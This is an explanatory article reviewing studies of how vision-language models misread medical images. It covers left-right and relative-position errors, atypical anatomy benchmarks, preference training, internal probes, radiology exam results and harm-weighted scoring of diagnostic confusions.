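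Google's explanation is plausible, because a model that learns from dictated reports will also learn their mistakes, and Med-Gemini had apparently found a real stroke. The mistake is still a safety problem, because a reader who sees only the report has to guess which structure the model meant. Human review did not catch it. The research paper had more than 50 authors, and it still contained the term when The Verge published its article on August 4, 2025, almost 15 months after the paper's date in the AI Incident Database (*Incident 1164*). This single case does not show how often models invent anatomical terms.

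### Left and right on a scan

Radiologists view a frontal X-ray as if the patient were standing opposite them, so the patient's left side appears on the right of the image. Standard CT and MRI slices across the body follow the same convention, as if viewed from the patient's feet. In a report, "left" always means the patient's left, so anyone who goes by the left of the screen will name the wrong side every time.

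VLMs can confuse left and right in medical images. *MedGround* (2026) used a VLM to check whether descriptions of chest X-rays matched marked regions, and the VLM rejected valid descriptions that mentioned left or right. After a reminder of the display convention, it accepted 97.22% of descriptions, up from 88.95%. The acceptance rate doesn't measure accuracy, so some of the increase could come from the model becoming more lenient.

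Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, measured wrong-side errors directly. They asked models to draw a box around a named organ on images from SLAKE. For 56 requests that specified a side, such as "left kidney", they counted how often the centre of the model's box fell in the opposite half of the image from the centre of the correct one. On a larger set of 418 requests, they also measured how well the boxes overlapped, using

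overlap = area shared by the two boxes ÷ total area that the two boxes cover.

A perfect box scores 1. The same box in the middle of every image scores 0.10 on average.

| Model | Boxes on the wrong side | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.1% | 0.20 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 73.2% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 0.16 |

A model that guessed the side at random would be wrong about half the time. GPT-5.1 and GLM-4V-Plus were wrong far more often, which suggests that they often treated "left" as the left of the image. If so, a reminder like the one in *MedGround* might reduce these errors, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

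GPT-5.5 did much better than the earlier GPT-5.1, but Gemini 3 Flash did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a newer model is not necessarily safer in this respect. GPT-5.5's perfect result came from only 56 requests, so its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. A box on the correct side can also be in the wrong place, and on the smallest quarter of targets, GPT-5.5's mean overlap was only 0.056.

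The way image encoders learn may be part of the cause. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested models on the letter E from eye charts, turned to face different directions. The models usually read the right-facing E correctly, and when they misread the others, they mostly gave the same direction. The paper points out that training on image–caption pairs rewards recognising what an image shows more than how it is oriented. A caption such as "chest X-ray with pneumonia" fits an X-ray and its mirror image equally well. Most training images are also upright, so an uncertain model can default to the usual orientation.

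### Relative position

Wolf and colleagues built a benchmark called MIRP (Medical Imaging Relative Positioning) to test whether models can tell where one structure lies in relation to another. Each question has the form "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" and comes with a single slice from an abdominal CT scan. Half the correct answers are "yes". The researchers took 4,878 slices from two public collections, outlined the organs with segmentation software and worked out each answer from the positions of the two structures' centres. They also rotated and flipped the slices at random, so knowing where organs normally lie would not help.

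GPT-4o and three smaller open models, Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro, were instructed to answer from the image rather than from their knowledge of anatomy. All four scored about 50%, no better than chance.

Wolf and colleagues then placed a letter, number or coloured dot on each of the two structures and included these markers in the question, as in "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?" The best score, from GPT-4o, rose only to about 60%. When the researchers removed the organ names and asked "Is the letter A below the letter B?", GPT-4o scored over 85% with letters and Pixtral over 75% with dots. Both versions marked the organs' positions, so the organ names seem to have lowered the scores. Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro also did poorly with markers on a plain white image, which suggests a more general weakness in judging position.

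The researchers had further evidence that GPT-4o was answering from anatomical knowledge. They marked its answers to the left–right questions twice, against the flipped or rotated slice and against standard anatomy. Its answers matched the slice 50.6% of the time and standard anatomy 75.7% of the time. For Pixtral, the figures were 50.8% and 57.4%.

GPT-4o may have failed the left–right questions partly because it followed radiological convention despite its instructions. Radiologists use "right" for the patient's right, and the liver stays on that side however the image is flipped. This cannot explain the whole failure, because GPT-4o's overall and left–right scores were both close to 50%. Its score on the "above" and "below" questions, where the convention does not matter, must therefore have been close to 50% too.

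MIRP used only abdominal CT slices and tested no medical VLMs, and the models it did test are now old. The closest later evidence is the organ-finding test by Chen and colleagues. Results varied widely between models, but the test did not cover the relation between two organs.

### When the patient differs from the textbook

A model that answers from anatomical knowledge will usually be right about ordinary images, but it goes wrong when the patient has an anatomical variant, a naturally occurring departure from textbook anatomy. Horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys join at their lower ends, affects about 1 person in 500. Extra fingers or toes occur in roughly 1 in 800 to 1 in 2,700 births. Situs inversus, a mirror-image arrangement of the organs, affects about 1 in 10,000 people. Although each is uncommon, a busy hospital will see many patients with some variant.

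Mayer and colleagues built AdversarialAnatomyBench to test whether models recognize atypical anatomy. It pairs 100 images of atypical anatomy with 100 matched images of typical anatomy, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound and photographs. The questions are simple, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. Both images in a pair have the same question but different correct answers. A program that ignored the images and always gave the textbook answer would score close to 100% on the typical images and 0% on the atypical ones.

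One study tested 25 models and three medical students in their third, fourth and sixth years. The models averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on atypical anatomy.

| | Typical anatomy | Atypical anatomy | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 8.2 | 9% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 36.0 | 45% | 49.1% |
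| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 40.8% | 26.3 | 39% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 41.0 | 51% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 6.9 | 16% | 41.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 36.9 | 53% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 26.0% | 55.1 | 68% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87.0% | 18.0% | 69.0 | 79% | 76.0% |

The table gives each drop both in percentage points and as a percentage of the original score, because the two are easy to confuse. GPT-5 lost 36.0 percentage points, which is 45% of its original score (36.0 ÷ 79.9). The "39–51%" in the paper's abstract is the relative drop for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. A small drop is not always a good sign. Gemma 3 4B lost only 6.9 points because it was already wrong on most typical images.

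The bias rate in the last column is

bias rate = atypical images that get the textbook answer ÷ all atypical images.

GPT-5 answered 56.1% of the atypical questions wrongly, including 49.1% where it gave the textbook answer. Textbook answers therefore made up about 88% of its errors. Across the 25 models, this share ranged from 41% to 95%. The students answered far fewer questions wrongly (17.0%), but most of their errors were also textbook answers (11.7% of the questions).

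The bias rate is most informative for counting questions. If a question has only two possible answers, such as left or right, every wrong answer is the textbook answer, whatever caused the error. A count can be wrong in many ways, yet the models answered "five" for 74% of the hands and feet with extra digits. They reported two ureters (the tubes from kidney to bladder) in 84% of cases where one was duplicated, and two separate kidneys in 96% of cases where the kidneys were fused. The kidney result may depend partly on wording, because a horseshoe kidney can reasonably be described as one fused organ or two joined kidneys.

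Poor image quality does not seem to explain the results. Mayer and colleagues lowered the resolution and contrast of all the images and added noise, and the gap between typical and atypical anatomy remained. But the benchmark is small. For example, only four of its atypical images test the position of the heart. The general-purpose models all date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to later ones.

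### Why size, prompts and longer reasoning helped little

As with the pneumothorax questions that nearly always had the answer "no", a model loses little accuracy in training if it doesn't check for anatomy as rare as a horseshoe kidney. The same would be true of a larger model trained on the same scans. Mayer and colleagues compared five sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.0% on typical anatomy but only from 25.0% to 25.9% on atypical anatomy.

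When the researchers warned in the prompt that an image might show rare or non-standard anatomy, seven of eight models improved on the atypical images by 4 to 14 percentage points, while GLM-4.5V got 6 points worse. Even then, no model came close to its accuracy on typical images. The gap also remained when the researchers showed each model one typical and one atypical example. Asking the models to describe the image first, to ignore prior knowledge, or to reason in German, in case the habit was specific to English, did not close it either.

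More reasoning made almost no difference to the scores. GPT-5 scored 42.9%, 43.9% and 43.0% on atypical anatomy at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.9% with a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens and 44.0% with 24,576. The authors argue that more reasoning cannot recover details the model never extracted from the image.

They found some support for this by asking two models to draw a box around each organ or finger instead of stating a number. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right number of boxes on 83.7% of the typical images and 9.9% of the atypical ones, so the error does not come only from repeating a stock phrase like "two kidneys". They also compared the image encoders' vectors for typical and atypical images, which were often close together. This evidence is weaker because they compared the distance between the closest typical–atypical pair with the median distance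 between typical images, and a minimum will often be smaller than a median.

However, text in the prompt can reverse the bias. In another experiment, the researchers told the models that an image probably showed atypical anatomy, suggested an atypical answer, and asked them to answer differently only if the image gave direct evidence. The suggestion was correct for atypical images and wrong for typical ones. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on atypical anatomy but fell from 80% to 42% on typical anatomy. A mistaken note in a patient's record could therefore lead a model to report anatomy that the patient does not have. Such prompts cannot be used to correct the bias, because whoever writes them must already know the answer.

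Mayer and colleagues also tested whether the bias would affect clinical decisions, using two-option questions for 70 of the images. One question showed an early-pregnancy ultrasound and asked whether to schedule a routine scan or refer the patient for genetic counselling and possibly amniocentesis (taking fluid from the womb with a needle). The earlier pattern reversed, and GPT-5 chose correctly for 88.6% of the atypical images but only 22.9% of the typical ones. The models tended to pick the more cautious option whatever the image showed. In practice, that could lead to unnecessary referrals and invasive tests for patients with normal anatomy. Mayer and colleagues call these results preliminary because the answers depended heavily on the wording of the options.

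### Near-perfect scores for naming anatomy

A more recent study seems to contradict much of this. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five models answered 298 multiple-choice radiology questions in Chinese or English, 198 of them with an image. Two radiologists read the reasoning each model gave for the image questions and found that the models had correctly identified the organ or body region in 99.0% to 100% of cases.

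Llama 4 Maverick was in both studies. It identified the anatomy in 99.0% of these exam questions but correctly answered only 67.1% of Mayer and colleagues' questions on typical anatomy and 40.8% on atypical anatomy. The inclusion of newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the five tested here therefore explains at most part of the difference between the studies.

Recognising that a scan shows the kidneys is much easier than noticing that they are joined, and a model can do the first without the second. Similarly, a model may recognise a wrist but name the wrong bone in it, as in the study by Sivri and colleagues. Exam images are usually chosen to show a disease, so a model that assumes textbook anatomy will be right for most of them.

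The text of an exam question can also reveal the body part, through the patient's symptoms or the answer options. This could help explain why the models gave the correct location of the lesion (the abnormal area) in 84.8% to 95.5% of cases but identified the lesion itself in only 68.2% to 88.4%. Yuanbao, a Chinese chatbot, located 168 lesions and identified 135, so in at least 33 cases it gave the right location for a lesion it had not identified. It may have detected an abnormality there and misinterpreted it, or it may have inferred the location from the question.

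The 99% figure is good evidence that current models rarely mistake a chest for an abdomen in exam questions. It doesn't measure how well they count organs, tell left from right or recognise anatomical variants.

### Training models to avoid anatomical errors

One possible remedy is preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, tested nine versions of the most common method on two medical models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. For an image V and a question Q, with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the basic training loss is

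loss = −log σ( β log [P(y₊ | V, Q) ÷ P₀(y₊ | V, Q)] − β log [P(y₋ | V, Q) ÷ P₀(y₋ | V, Q)] ).

P is the probability from the model in training, and P₀ is the probability from a fixed copy made before training. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than the fixed copy does. For the student's X-ray, y₊ could be "right upper lobe" and y₋ "left upper lobe".

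Existing versions of preference training did little to reduce anatomical errors. Two experts reviewed 40 image captions and 40 chest X-ray reports from LLaVA-Med before and after training. The version that reduced severe errors most used rejected answers that GPT-4o had written by adding false details to correct ones. With this version, the share of captions with severe misreadings fell from 82.5% to 50%, but the number that misidentified the anatomy rose from 6 to 11. In the reports, errors of side or position fell from 3 to 1, while vague locations, such as "right lung" for "right lower lobe", rose from 9 to 22. Some of this increase may reflect the removal of worse errors, since a caption that no longer mistakes a pathology slide for a photograph can still name the wrong tissue.

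Kim and colleagues then built training pairs around these specific errors. GPT-4o made the rejected answers by changing only the relevant word in a correct answer, for example from "right" to "left". The researchers also found a similar image with the disease on the other side to use as the rejected image. After this training, LLaVA-Med's accuracy on questions about side or position rose from 26.6% to 36.0%, compared with 32.9% for the best existing version. On questions that required identifying anatomy, it rose from 40.3% to 45.6%, compared with 43.4% for the best existing version.

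Targeted pairs can therefore reduce anatomical errors, but LLaVA-Med still got nearly two-thirds of the questions about side or position wrong. The researchers tested the targeted training on question answering, not on report writing, where vague locations had become more common. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, and the gains may differ in larger or newer models.

Other ways of adding anatomical information have also had some success. In *Localization Lens for Improving Medical Vision-Language Models*, Farooq, Taj and colleagues (2026) gave models extra, expert-checked representations of anatomy and position, and report accuracy gains of up to 6.2% on medical image questions. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions and answers from SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Its answers on SLAKE improved, but it stopped drawing boxes and responded to requests for them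 with text such as "Left Lung". When the researchers made about 15% of the training examples box-drawing tasks, the model kept its improvement in answering questions, and its mean overlap on new images reached 0.36, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5.5.

Cropping the image to the relevant organ lowered accuracy, even with perfectly placed boxes. In a set of 589 questions about anatomy and abnormalities, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the questions with short, fixed answers fell from 84.8% to 66.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the crop removes surrounding structures the model needs, including those that distinguish left from right.

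## Confusion between conditions that look alike

A brain abscess is a pocket of pus, which doctors usually treat with antibiotics and drainage. A glioblastoma is a fast-growing brain tumour, which they usually treat with a combination of surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy. On an MRI scan taken after an injection of contrast dye, both can appear as a dark centre with a bright rim, which radiologists call ring enhancement. A model can locate the ring correctly and still name the wrong disease.

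Radiologists often distinguish an abscess from a tumour with a diffusion-weighted MRI image, on which pus usually looks bright and the dead tissue inside a tumour usually does not. A model that receives only the contrast image may lack enough information to distinguish them. Even when the images contain enough information, the image encoder or the language model can lose it.

### Encoder errors and language-model errors

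If the encoder produces nearly the same vectors for an abscess and a tumour, the language model receives nearly the same input for both. Neither a better prompt nor longer reasoning can then recover the difference. In the notation of mutual information,

I(D; A | Q) ≤ I(D; v | Q),

where D is the disease, A the answer, Q the question and v the encoder's vectors. Beyond what the question gives away, the answer cannot contain more information about the disease than the vectors do.

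The language model may also give the same answer to both vectors even when they differ clearly. Retraining the encoder would not fix this error, which could happen if the language model's training text mentions glioblastoma far more often than abscess after the words "ring-enhancing lesion".

Standard training does little to teach an encoder fine distinctions, because most of the mismatched captions for an image describe something obviously different, such as a knee or a normal chest. An encoder can do well without learning to tell an abscess from a tumour. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov et al., 2026) describes a possible remedy called hard negatives, which are wrong descriptions that read much like the correct one but differ on a clinically important point. Training starts with easy contrasts and moves to harder ones as the encoder improves.

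Their company, Harrison.ai, trained the encoder this way on about six million image–report pairs, covering X-rays and mammograms but not MRI. The company reports that, of the models it evaluated, only the finished model reached the pass standard in a simulated British radiology exam. That result reflects the whole training process, so it does not show how much the hard negatives contributed. No regulator has cleared the model for clinical use.

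### How well encoders separate diseases

McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, looked for both causes in four small open models. They compared two general models, LLaVA and Gemma 3, with their medically trained counterparts, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. The models had to detect brain tumours on MRI, pneumonia on chest X-rays, melanoma in close-up images of moles, and invasive breast cancer in patches of tissue slides. Each task had 50 positive and 50 negative images. Only the melanoma task involved distinguishing two conditions that look alike, since the others compared a disease with its absence.

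The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV):

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV ÷ (sensitivity + PPV).

MedGemma's average F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 83 for brain tumours, 59 for pneumonia and 38 for breast cancer. On the skin and breast tasks, most of the models performed close to chance. Medical training did not reliably help. LLaVA scored 66 on brain tumours, but the medically trained LLaVA-Med scored 25.

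When half the images are positive, a model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 67, and one that always answers "no" has an F1 of 0. LLaVA-Med got exactly 50% of the pneumonia images right with every one-word version of the question, and its F1 was 67 for four versions and 0 for the other two. These are the scores a model would get by giving the same answer for every X-ray within each version.

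McLaughlin and colleagues ranked the tasks by how many visual features a diagnosis requires and concluded that the models fail as difficulty rises. The tasks also differ in image type and in how much similar material was in the models' training data, so difficulty may not fully explain the failures.

To find out where the information was lost, they measured how well the encoder's vectors grouped by diagnosis. For one image, the silhouette score is

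s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to images with the same diagnosis and b is the average distance to images with the other one. A score near 1 means that the two groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. Brain MRI scans averaged 0.10 and chest X-rays only 0.026, which suggests that the encoders barely separated pneumonia from healthy lungs. The skin images fell in between. Their vectors differed to some extent between melanoma and harmless moles, yet the models still answered close to chance, which points to the language model.

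Even 0.10 is a low silhouette score, but a low score does not prove that the vectors lack the information needed to tell two diseases apart. A few of the many numbers in each vector could separate the diseases perfectly while the rest vary for unrelated reasons and pull the score towards 0.

In another experiment, the models described each image freely and GPT-5.1 inferred the diagnosis from the description alone. This should have helped if the models had recognised the disease but failed to choose the right option. Gemma's F1 on pneumonia rose by about 10 points, while results on breast cancer stayed near chance. On skin cancer, Gemma's F1 rose by 23 points to 65, still below the 67 it would have scored by calling every mole malignant.

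### Reading answers from a model's internal layers

A more direct method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside the model. Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026), in *MedProb*, applied it to 14 general models and their 14 medically trained counterparts. A language model processes its input in a series of layers. At each layer, the researchers took the vector h for the last piece of the prompt, by which point the model has taken in the image and the question. They then fitted

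P(answer) = softmax(Wh + b),

where softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities. The probe learned W and b from up to 1,000 labelled examples, and the model itself did not change. If the probe is right where the model's written answer is wrong, the model had usable information that it did not express.

The probes were much more accurate than the written answers. Averaged over PathVQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 57.1% when it wrote its answers and 79.5% through the probe. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 69.0% and 82.0%. Awkward phrasing in the written answers explained only part of the gap. For three other models, picking the option the model gave the highest probability raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 64.4%, while the probes reached 78.6%.

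Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is often getting the answer out of the model, but their own control experiments weaken this conclusion. Probes trained with blank images still scored 67% to 68% on SLAKE and VQA-RAD, so the image added only about 7 to 16 percentage points. The probes had also learned from labelled examples, while the models had not. When the researchers trained two models on the same question sets, the models' written answers caught up with the probe on PathVQA, where the gap had been widest. The probe stayed ahead by about 5 points on SLAKE and 11 on VQA-RAD.

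A probe may also learn patterns specific to the question set it was trained on. With InternVL3-1B, a probe trained on PathVQA scored 57.4% on SLAKE, well below the 75.7% the model scored by writing its own answers.

The researchers read 300 responses by hand and found some questions that both the model and the probe got wrong. One concerned a brain MRI with ring-enhancing lesions. One model correctly explained that abscesses and some tumours cause this pattern, but answered that these lesions had no ring. The other model attributed them to multiple sclerosis. The probes for both models were also wrong, which the researchers take as a sign that neither model clearly represented the ring internally.

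That is a reasonable guess about this scan, but one image cannot establish it. A probe that is right about 80% of the time will get about one question in five wrong, even where the model has relevant information. A simple probe can also miss information that is spread across layers or stored in a more complicated form, though this is less likely because a more flexible probe did no better on average in the two models tested. The vectors come from the language model, so a failed probe cannot show whether the encoder, the connector or an early language layer lost the ring. A stronger test would apply probes to both the encoder and the later layers, using many confirmed abscesses and tumours.

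Tests of newer models also suggest that much of the loss occurs before the model starts to reason about the findings. *ABRA* (2026) had models assign breast scans to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. When given the correct findings (the "oracle" condition), Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash all had a perfect outcome score of 1.00. When they had to get the findings from the scans themselves, they scored 0.64, 0.32 and 0.18. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, scoring 0.58 with the correct findings and 0.50 without them, so many of its errors had another cause.

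A model's probabilities can contain useful information that its final answer does not reflect. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. MedGemma 1.5 reached 0.821 on 436 brain MRI scans, some of them spoiled by patient movement, but no model's top answer beat chance on that task. The task concerned image quality, not disease, but the same could happen with two similar diagnoses if a model always gave the more common one the higher probability.

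### One hundred brain and spine cases

The studies so far mostly used yes/no or multiple-choice questions, but a radiologist has to name the disease without a list of options. Meddeb, Rangus and colleagues (2025) tested five models this way in *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation*, using 100 cases from Radiopaedia, a free online teaching collection. The cases included 28 tumours, 19 vascular diseases and 9 infections, and the researchers rated 65 of the 100 as straightforward. Most cases had one or a few images, which a neuroradiologist had picked because they showed the disease clearly. The models and the human specialists also received an average of about nine words of text, giving the patient's age, sex and a clinical summary.

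| | Correct first diagnosis | Correct diagnosis among top three | Harmful diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologists (mean) | 86.2% | not measured | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 35% | 52% | 28% |
| OpenAI o1 | 27% | 47% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 24% | 43% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 23% | 40% | 32% |
| Grok-2-vision | 9% | 21% | 45% |

Even with three attempts, the best model included the right disease in its list only about half the time. All five models scored below 10% on congenital and developmental disorders.

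The reviewers also classified what had gone wrong. One answer could contain several types of error.

| Error | Gemini 2.0 | Grok-2-vision |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate description of the findings | 35% | 72% |
| Overlooked disease | 27% | 41% |
| Wrong anatomical location | 26% | 53% |
| Invented findings | 17% | 42% |
| Wrong type of scan or MRI sequence | 6% | 27% |

Some of these errors lead directly to a look-alike diagnosis. In a case of lymphoma, a model described a "dural tail", a thickening of the brain's lining that radiologists usually associate with meningioma, a different tumour. Most models also mistook susceptibility-weighted MRI images, which are sensitive to traces of old bleeding, for ordinary ones, and then consistently misread diseases that radiologists recognise by those traces. OpenAI o1 received front-to-back brain slices of a kind often used to examine the hippocampus.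 It suggested scarring there, but the hippocampus was normal and the patient had a rare benign tumour elsewhere.

The reviewers sorted harmful diagnoses into treatment delay (16% for Gemini 2.0), misclassification (11%) and overdiagnosis (1%). The reviewers knew whether each answer came from a person or an AI, which may have influenced their judgement. The specialists' harm rate of 15% is slightly higher than their error rate of 13.8%, so the two figures probably do not measure exactly the same thing.

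All five models are now old, and their low scores also depend on how little text they received. Meddeb and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4V diagnosed 69% of brain MRI cases when it had the image, annotations, the medical history and a written description of the findings. The description helped most, and GPT-4V did poorly with the image alone.

### Radiology's Last Exam

In September 2025, a team at Ashoka University in India released *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), which tests general chatbots on 50 cases chosen because they trouble radiologists in practice or in board exams. Each case is a single X-ray, CT or MRI image with no patient history. Two radiologists selected only cases with one clear diagnosis that a reader could make from the image, and the team keeps the cases private so that developers cannot train on them.

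Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five models each gave a single diagnosis per case. An exact match earned 1 point and a partly correct answer earned 0.5. The team ran each model three times through its public website.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
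| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

With only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's score runs from 20% to 42%. The paper also gives scores by type of scan, but these cannot be right as printed, because the trainees score at least 53% on every type but only 45% overall.

More reasoning made almost no difference to GPT-5's score. Through OpenAI's API, the model scored 25% at low reasoning effort and 26% at high effort, while the average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds.

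The researchers then read the models' reasoning and classified the mistakes as perceptual, interpretive or communication errors, using answers from GPT-5 as examples.

| Group | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Missing a visible finding | GPT-5 did not report a ballooned ureter that was clearly visible to radiologists |
| Perceptual | Reporting a finding that is absent | In the same case, it described cysts in normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease |
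| Perceptual | Placing a finding wrongly | It recognised a cyst in the chest but did not place it in the heart's right atrium |
| Interpretive | Linking a finding to the wrong disease | It noticed a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder instead of a separated joint above it |
| Interpretive | Stopping too early | It saw an abnormality in the brainstem and settled on one disease without considering others |
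| Communication | Contradicting its own findings | It described over-inflated lungs and then called the chest X-ray normal |

The paper lists four biases that can contribute to these errors. One is a preference for diagnoses common in training data. For example, GPT-5 tended to interpret several unusual chest diseases as pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. Another comes from the wording of the task. When a patient had two abnormal connections between bones in the foot, GPT-5 identified both but named only one in its diagnosis, probably because the prompt asked for a single answer.

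A model's reasoning text is only indirect evidence that perceptual errors come from the encoder and interpretive errors from the language model, because the language model writes that text and may leave out or misstate what influenced the answer. The paper describes the patterns as observed tendencies, not established mechanisms. The taxonomy is still useful for describing errors consistently.

### Gains with newer models

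Two months after the first results, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and the same team tested it on the same cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 51% through the web interface, above the trainees' 45% but well below the radiologists' 83%. Three runs through the programming interface averaged 57%, ranging from 52% to 60%.

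Gemini 3 Pro correctly diagnosed a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had missed. GPT-5's answer had shifted between Crohn's disease and a bowel that had folded into itself. Gemini 3 Pro located the swollen appendix, described the inflamed fat around it and explicitly ruled out five similar conditions, including Crohn's disease. The example is encouraging, but the team chose it because it showed a clear improvement.

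Gemini 3 Pro also did well on Radiology's Last Exam 2.0, a new set of 200 cases from 2026. It had the highest raw accuracy of the 16 models tested, close to that of human experts, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Version 1 used different cases, so the two results can't be treated as a single trend, but the 30% from September 2025 clearly no longer describes the best models.

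Other tests show the same trend, but their absolute scores differ widely. AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* describes progress on quiz questions from the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. Datta and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI o1 scored 59% on such questions, with no statistically significant difference from expert radiologists. Its successor, o3, scored 23% on Radiology's Last Exam.

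*Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) used 106 multiple-choice questions from Radiopaedia, the same source as the 100-case study. Experts averaged 91.5%. GPT-5 scored 23.6 percentage points lower and Gemini 2.5 scored 21.7 points lower, so both were close to 70%, about twice Gemini 2.0's score without answer options. Some of that difference comes from better models and some from the options, which may leave out the condition a model would have confused with the right one. The study also found that models with higher average scores did not always answer more consistently from run to run.

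### Which conditions a model confuses

A confusion matrix shows which diseases a model mixes up, while an accuracy score only shows how often it is wrong. Each row of the matrix is a correct diagnosis, each column is the model's answer, and each cell counts the cases with that combination.

*DALPHIN* (2026), a pathology benchmark, shows how much a single score can hide. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to decide whether tissue contained a tumour, its F1 was an impressive 0.925. Its sensitivity was 98.7%, its positive predictive value 87.1% and its specificity 50%. Scaled to 1,000 cases, these figures correspond to roughly this matrix:

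| | Model reports a tumour | Model reports no tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour present | 764 | 10 |
| No tumour | 113 | 113 |

The model missed very few tumours but reported a tumour in half of the cases without one. These false positives barely lower the F1 score, because F1 leaves out true negatives (the bottom-right cell) and most of the test cases had tumours. A program that always answered "tumour" would have an F1 of about 0.87.

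With more than two diseases, the matrix also separates minor confusions from dangerous ones. Take a hypothetical set of 100 brain scans with 35 cases of tumour X, 35 of the similar tumour Y and 30 abscesses. Model A confuses the two tumours with each other:

| Model A | Answers X | Answers Y | Answers abscess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour X | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Tumour Y | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Abscess | 0 | 0 | 30 |

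Model B recognises every tumour but mistakes most abscesses for tumours:

| Model B | Answers X | Answers Y | Answers abscess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour X | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Tumour Y | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Abscess | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Both models misread 20 scans, so both have an accuracy of 80%.

### Weighting errors by harm

Harm-weighted scoring gives each kind of error a cost and adds up the total:

total cost = Σᵢ Σⱼ Nᵢⱼ × Cᵢⱼ.

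A model's total penalty is the sum of Nᵢⱼ × Cᵢⱼ over all pairs of diseases, where Nᵢⱼ is the number of patients with disease i whom the model assigned to disease j, and Cᵢⱼ is the penalty for that mistake. Correct answers have a penalty of 0. Suppose that confusing the two similar tumours has a penalty of 1, because the early treatment is much the same, and that calling an abscess a tumour has a penalty of 10, because the infection goes untreated. Model A confuses the two tumours in 20 patients, so its total penalty is 20 × 1 = 20. Model B calls an abscess a tumour in 20 patients, so its total penalty is 20 × 10 = 200.

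The two possible errors may not be equally harmful. Mistaking a tumour for an abscess might do less harm than the reverse if doctors soon notice that antibiotics are not working, but more if the delay lets the tumour grow.

The mix of patients matters as much as the penalties assigned to each error. Abscesses make up 30% of the hypothetical test set, far more than most hospitals would see. If a hospital had 3 abscesses and 97 tumours, and each model kept the same error rates, Model B would mistake 2 abscesses for tumours, for a penalty of 20. Model A would mistake about 28 tumours for abscesses, for a penalty of 28. Model B would have the lower total, but a hospital might reject it anyway because it misses two out of three abscesses, and set a minimum sensitivity for abscess alongside the total penalty.

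The harm from each possible mistake can also guide the order of a differential diagnosis. Suppose that mistaking an abscess for a tumour has a harm of 10, and the reverse mistake has a harm of 2. If p is the probability that a lesion is an abscess, treating it as a tumour has an expected harm of 10p, and treating it as an abscess has an expected harm of 2(1 − p). The second is lower whenever p is above 1/6, so above that threshold doctors should rule out an abscess first, even if a tumour is considerably more likely. This only works if the model's probabilities are reliable.

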